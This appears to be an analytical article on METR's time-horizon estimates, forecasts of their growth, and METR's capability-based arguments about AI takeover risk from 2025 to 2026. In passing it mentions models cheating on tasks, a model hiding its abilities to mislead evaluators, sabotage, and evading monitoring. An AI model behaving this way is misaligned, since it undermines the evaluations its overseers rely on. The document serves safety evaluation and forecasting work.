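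METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI gave it any information on the subject, and later received confidential information that made it more confident in its conclusions. It believed that most reasonable versions of the projection would stay below 20 hours. It acknowledged that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

### How the projection turned out

None of OpenAI's models with a usable estimate exceeded the limit by April. GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes, according to *AGI Progress Journal*, and GPT-5.3-Codex's was below Opus 4.6's 12 hours. GPT-5.4's preliminary horizon was reportedly about 5.7 hours, or 13 hours if METR counted cheating as success, still just under the limit.

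The projection's caution proved useful. GPT-5.2 came out only about three weeks after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and its horizon was already longer than the simple four-month extrapolation gave for mid-April. The change of task suite probably explains some of the difference.

The test is incomplete, however, because METR's chart had no horizon for GPT-5.5 and the projection was also meant to cover unreleased models. If OpenAI's internal models were 60 days ahead, the model it had in April would have become public around June, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fall above or below the limit depending on how METR scored the model's cheating, so they can't show whether the projection held.

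Anthropic's models came closer to the limit and may have passed it. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, 14 hours 30 minutes, exceeded the limit of 13 hours 25 minutes two months early, but the corrected estimate of 12 hours did not. However, the limit rose over time, and METR's numbers imply that it was only about 10 hours when Opus 4.6 came out in early February, which is below both estimates. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and METR later estimated the horizon of an early version at 16 hours or more.

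These results don't refute the projection, because METR based it on the growth of OpenAI's models. The results were also measured on TH1.1, while the projection used TH1. Switching to TH1.1 raised the horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 11 to 55%. Applying the same increases to the projection would give a limit of roughly 15 to 21 hours, which might or might not have been above Mythos Preview's horizon. Even so, Anthropic's results show why a limit on one company's progress can't be used as a limit for the whole industry.

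### Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which would bring the longest to somewhat under 20 hours, but she raised her estimate because the recent trend might be faster. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

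By March 5, she thought this was much too low. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of rapid progress. She now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them.

METR's November result of up to 27 hours on TH2 is closer to Cotra's original forecast than to her revised one. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 35 hours by the end of December. Cotra may still be right about tasks like those in the old suite, because the new tasks could be harder for AI than old ones of the same length. The companies may also have unreleased models with longer horizons. But the published figures give little support to her revision, which relied heavily on the uncertain result for Opus 4.6.

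*AGI Progress Journal* made a more aggressive forecast from the same result. It assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking and predicted that models would reach a time horizon of 60 hours by July 2026. Four months after that date, METR's best figure was less than half as long.

Cotra also questioned whether horizons would still be meaningful at such lengths. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a team can usually split a month-long project into parts. If most long projects are really collections of shorter tasks, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to work together on projects of any size. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A colleague at METR suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time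 one person would need.

### The 3.6-month doubling time

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. METR's January estimate for the period since 2023 was 131 days, so the new doubling time was 16% shorter.

The change of suite could account for a difference of that size. The move from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, largely because METR measured the models on different tasks, and the move to TH2 changes the tasks again. Errors in the human times are a less likely explanation, because ErnestScribbler found that they have little effect on doubling times.

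Comparing the November result with GPT-5 gives a slower rate. To reach 27 hours by November 20, 2026, the time horizon would have to double about every 4.3 months from GPT-5's TH1 estimate, or every 5.3 months from its TH1.1 estimate. The doubling times are somewhat shorter if the model with the 27-hour horizon came out earlier in the autumn. This comparison also mixes suites, so it can't rule out a 3.6-month doubling time, but it suggests that the rate depends on the earlier models' TH2 estimates or on the period the trend covers.

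Evidence from other benchmarks also points to acceleration. METR assessed Anthropic's progress using ECI, the index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This finding did not depend on TH2, but it covers only one company, and outsiders can't fully check METR's explanation for the faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

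In data from actual work inside OpenAI, however, Naam found that the length of task the company's models could complete at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short period for measuring a trend, and OpenAI's internal tasks differ from METR's. But if growth on OpenAI's tasks remains slower, the 3.6-month rate will describe progress on well-defined, checkable tasks better than progress on everyday research.

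Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of growth rate. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated that models would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in mid-2029 on the long-run trend, but perhaps in 2027 or even late 2026 on the trend since 2024. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, models would reach one month in about September 2027 if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and in about June 2028 if it doubled every seven months.

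## From a time horizon to a judgement about risk

In November 2025, METR used its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to argue that the models OpenAI might build over the next six months carried a very low risk of an AI takeover. The argument depended on an upper limit to what those models could do. By June 2026, METR could no longer get such a limit from its software tasks, and it relied more on a few research tasks and on information from the developers.

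### The argument in November 2025

METR's reasoning had four premises:

1. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is an ordinary improvement on GPT-5, in line with the trend.
2. If the trend continues, OpenAI's models will have 50% horizons below about 20 hours for the next six months.
3. AI agents do worse in the real world than on benchmarks, so a horizon overstates their practical abilities.
4. To speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or to survive and replicate without people, a model would need more ability than that.

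METR concluded that neither danger was likely. This conclusion applies only to models that follow the trend, and it doesn't cover other routes to a takeover. For example, a model might sabotage work at an AI company without being able to automate research or replicate. METR had assessed this risk for GPT-5 but didn't this time, because it had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover and thought a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the developer.

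The report does not give a horizon at which models would become dangerous. METR considered even 20 hours too short, so a model that passed that would weaken the argument but would not necessarily be a threat.

METR thought an agent below that limit would probably fail at least half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, or setting up a language model service that keeps running when hardware fails. It expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so agents would still fail more than a fifth of their attempts at day-long tasks, such as building an expert AI for a new board game.

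### What METR tested and what it took on trust

| Premise | METR's own evidence | What OpenAI supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The model is an ordinary improvement | Its horizon, two hand-scored projects, a small sample of its reasoning | Other benchmark scores, and assurances about training and hidden abilities |
| Horizons stay below about 20 hours | A projection from past horizons | Confidential information about the projection's assumptions |
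| Benchmarks overstate real ability | A trial with software developers, experience with earlier agents | — |
| Both dangers require more ability | METR's judgement of what each would involve | — |

METR sent OpenAI a list of questions on November 5 and received answers to the most critical ones five days later. OpenAI denied that it had suppressed the model's abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that the abilities METR measured were consistent with the increase in training compute, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results. On sabotage, OpenAI said it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

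METR verified none of this independently. A false answer would have mattered most if OpenAI had withheld a much better way of running the model. METR's projection reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, so a technique that lengthened every horizon by half would have raised it to about 20 hours.

METR also argued that the model was too unreliable to mislead evaluators in any sophisticated way, since its 80% horizon was unlikely to exceed two hours. A model that hid its abilities could make its horizon look short, so METR based this estimate on earlier models. That avoids a circular argument only if the new model was an ordinary improvement on the earlier ones, which is what METR was trying to establish.

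METR's most direct evidence about tasks of more than 20 hours came from two hand-scored projects. The model failed each project five times, and GPT-5 had failed both too. A model with a success rate above 45% on one of these projects would have less than a 5% chance of failing it five times in a row. Five failures are therefore just enough to support METR's claim that success was less likely than not. But three of the five attempts used an early checkpoint, and a model with an even chance of success would fail the other two a quarter of the time.

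METR had very few other tasks of this length. The Flash game and the language model service existed only as descriptions.

### Why a tenfold speed-up is a high bar

Suppose an engineer gives every task to an AI and redoes the failed ones by hand. Let *p* be the AI's success rate. Let *c* be the time the engineer spends instructing the AI and checking its work, as a share of the time the task would take by hand. Then

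speed-up = 1 / (c + 1 − p)

If *c* is 10%, an AI that succeeds half the time makes the engineer 1.7 times as fast, and one that succeeds 80% of the time makes them 3.3 times as fast. Only an AI that never fails would make them ten times as fast. METR thought that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require almost complete automation of engineering, with very little oversight.

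The formula is a simplification, because an engineer can ask the AI to try again or keep the useful parts of a failed attempt. According to METR's January note, properly converting a horizon into a research speed-up would require records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves. METR also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A better model may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

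METR's premise is weakest for work that a program can check. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve gives 90% success on tasks one-ninth as long as the 50% horizon. A model with a 20-hour horizon would then complete 90% of tasks lasting about 2 hours 15 minutes. If instructing it and checking its work took almost no time, *c* would be near zero and the speed-up would approach ten. So METR's case depends on how much AI research cannot be divided into short pieces that a program can check.

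METR had no comparable calculation for rogue replication. It reasoned that a model hiding from police or a bank's fraud team would need to be reliable at much more complex operations than those in METR's task suite. This is plausible, since a mistake against an opponent can end the attempt, but the suite's software tasks do not test this claim.

### Benchmarks and real work

Several of METR's findings support the premise that benchmarks overstate real ability. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Their performance also dropped substantially in follow-up work, described on METR's chart page, when METR scored agents' work as a whole rather than with a program. A program checks whether code passes tests, while a person can also consider whether it is readable, complete and fit to use. Horizons on METR's main suites use automatic scoring, so they leave out part of what an employer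 would want.

METR's other main evidence was an early 2025 trial in which experienced open-source developers worked with and without AI. They were 19% slower with it, according to the web summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. In the Codex-Max report, METR describes the result more cautiously as no or very limited benefit, even on short tasks. The best models at the time had horizons of about an hour.

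These results conflict less than they seem to. Based on Kwa and colleagues' comparison of contractors with maintainers, a task that takes a contractor an hour would take someone who already knows the code only 3 to 12 minutes. A developer could easily spend that long explaining the task to an AI and checking the answer.

The trial used models from early 2025, and later work points to larger benefits. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on November 30, 2026, randomly assigned participants to work with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tuned a model (gave an already trained model further training). Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

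The pilot compared two AI models, so it does not show how much either one sped people up relative to working without AI. It also used a single optimization task with a measurable result, the kind of work models do best. The 2025 trial covered developers' work on open-source software, which is harder to specify and score. The difference between the two results could therefore come from the tasks as well as from better models.

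According to Mowshowitz, METR's November assessment of Anthropic put most of the doubling in the company's rate of progress since October 2025 down to AI doing AI research, and METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. If AI caused more than half of the increase, it alone raised the rate by at least 50%. That is far below tenfold, although the two measures differ. Researchers could work much faster without capabilities improving at the same rate, because experiments also need computing power.

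The premise has therefore held up only partly. Benchmarks still seem to overstate real ability, but the near-zero benefit METR measured in early 2025 soon became a poor guide to newer models. Outsiders also cannot assess much of the evidence from inside Anthropic because, as METR disclosed, the company removed information that it said could help other AI developers move faster.

### Records from inside OpenAI and Google

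Naam's ratios at 80% success are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. They seem to show a much wider gap between benchmarks and real work, though he extrapolated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores. He made the same comparison with *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and found ratios of 111 and 114.

His OpenAI data came from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how coding agents affect its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives some of the report's success rates. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

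If those two to four hours are human working time, OpenAI's internal 50% horizon was probably between two and three hours. METR's longest horizon in November was 27 hours, about ten times as long. The comparison is loose, because METR's figure covers the best public models from any company, but it suggests that the gap at 50% success is much smaller than Naam's ratios at 80%.

Naam responds to three objections, including that ECI may not be the right measure. Naam replies that the choice of measure affects the size of the gap but does not remove it.

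Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam could not test this because Anthropic had not published equally detailed data, and he criticized the company for this. But the lead would have to be very large. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap represents about a year of progress, and a 33-fold gap about a year and a half.

The third objection is that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, a model would have to solve 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, raising the required success rate from 80% to 94% shortens the horizon by a factor of four to ten for recent models, as much as raising it from 50% to 80% does. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of Naam's gap, but they would shorten a 50% horizon by less than a factor of two.

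According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on work its employees assigned than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, and people disagree about what the difference means. A large gap supports the premise of METR's 2025 argument that horizons overstate practical ability. It is a problem for forecasts that treat the horizon as the length of real projects an AI can complete.

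### How METR judged models in 2026

An argument that a model poses little risk because it lacks ability needs an upper limit on the model's time horizon, but the estimate for the early Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which is only a lower limit. The top of the estimate's interval was 55 hours, well above the 20 hours METR had considered safe for OpenAI's models.

That spring, METR also reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. After seeing additional non-public material, METR (2026) concluded in its original review that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR was judging Anthropic's reasoning, so the claim could still be true. But the review shows that a developer has to establish much more than that its model falls below some time horizon.

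In June, METR tried to set a quick upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities using 38 of its hardest software tasks. The attempt failed because the model did too well, solving some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. It judged that Mythos 5 probably still could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success and information to focus on.

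METR had no robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol later that month, but it concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It also did not believe the model reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Without a robust horizon, METR relied more on the developer's benchmark scores than it had in 2025.

The GPT-5.6 Sol report also explains why METR tested capabilities more than alignment, meaning whether a model has the goals its developers intended. METR thought limited ability was the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control for current models, but expected alignment to matter more as models improved. Even a precise time horizon doesn't show whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring. METR thought checking this would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-deployment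 evaluation doesn't provide.

In September, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks aimed at AI research. They included Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which tests reasoning about conceptual arguments. Five tasks are far too few to fit METR's usual curve, so METR could not estimate a new 50% horizon from them. METR did not try to verify whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment.

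METR had already used both tasks to assess Claude Mythos 5.1, along with Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. METR disclosed that Anthropic supplied information for that assessment, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research at the company.

A small set of research tasks is more relevant to the question METR wants to answer than hundreds of varied software problems. A model that can speed up language model training might directly help an AI company. But the results have no common scale like human time, so METR cannot easily combine a speedrun result with a score for conceptual reasoning, or project the combined result six months ahead.

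METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its strong speedrun performance and information Anthropic had shared. METR was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. These observations date from September 23, although METR published them in November. For a broader view, METR referred readers to its later assessment of Anthropic because that assessment used much more internal information.

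### Tasks that require judgement

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction than to coding or mathematics, because a good choice is poorly defined or may take months to confirm. People might still have to choose the direction even if an AI excels at work that is easy to check, so METR's November update included tasks that require judgement.

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but newer models had improved at designing them. According to Newsroom America, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These findings are consistent if a design can narrowly meet METR's standard and still not be one its researchers would use.

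Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The task is relevant to AI research because researchers also have to recognize weak arguments when no experiment can settle the question.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

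These tasks are relevant to the tenfold threshold in METR's 2025 argument. If models speed up only the checkable part of research, the work left to people limits the overall gain. If that work takes 20% of researchers' time, automating everything else instantly and perfectly would make them only five times as fast. If it takes 10%, they would be ten times as fast at most.

METR has no doubling time for judgement from which to estimate how long this limit might last. The ratings depend on the opinions of a few experts, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar cannot be converted into hours. METR's Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expected trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.
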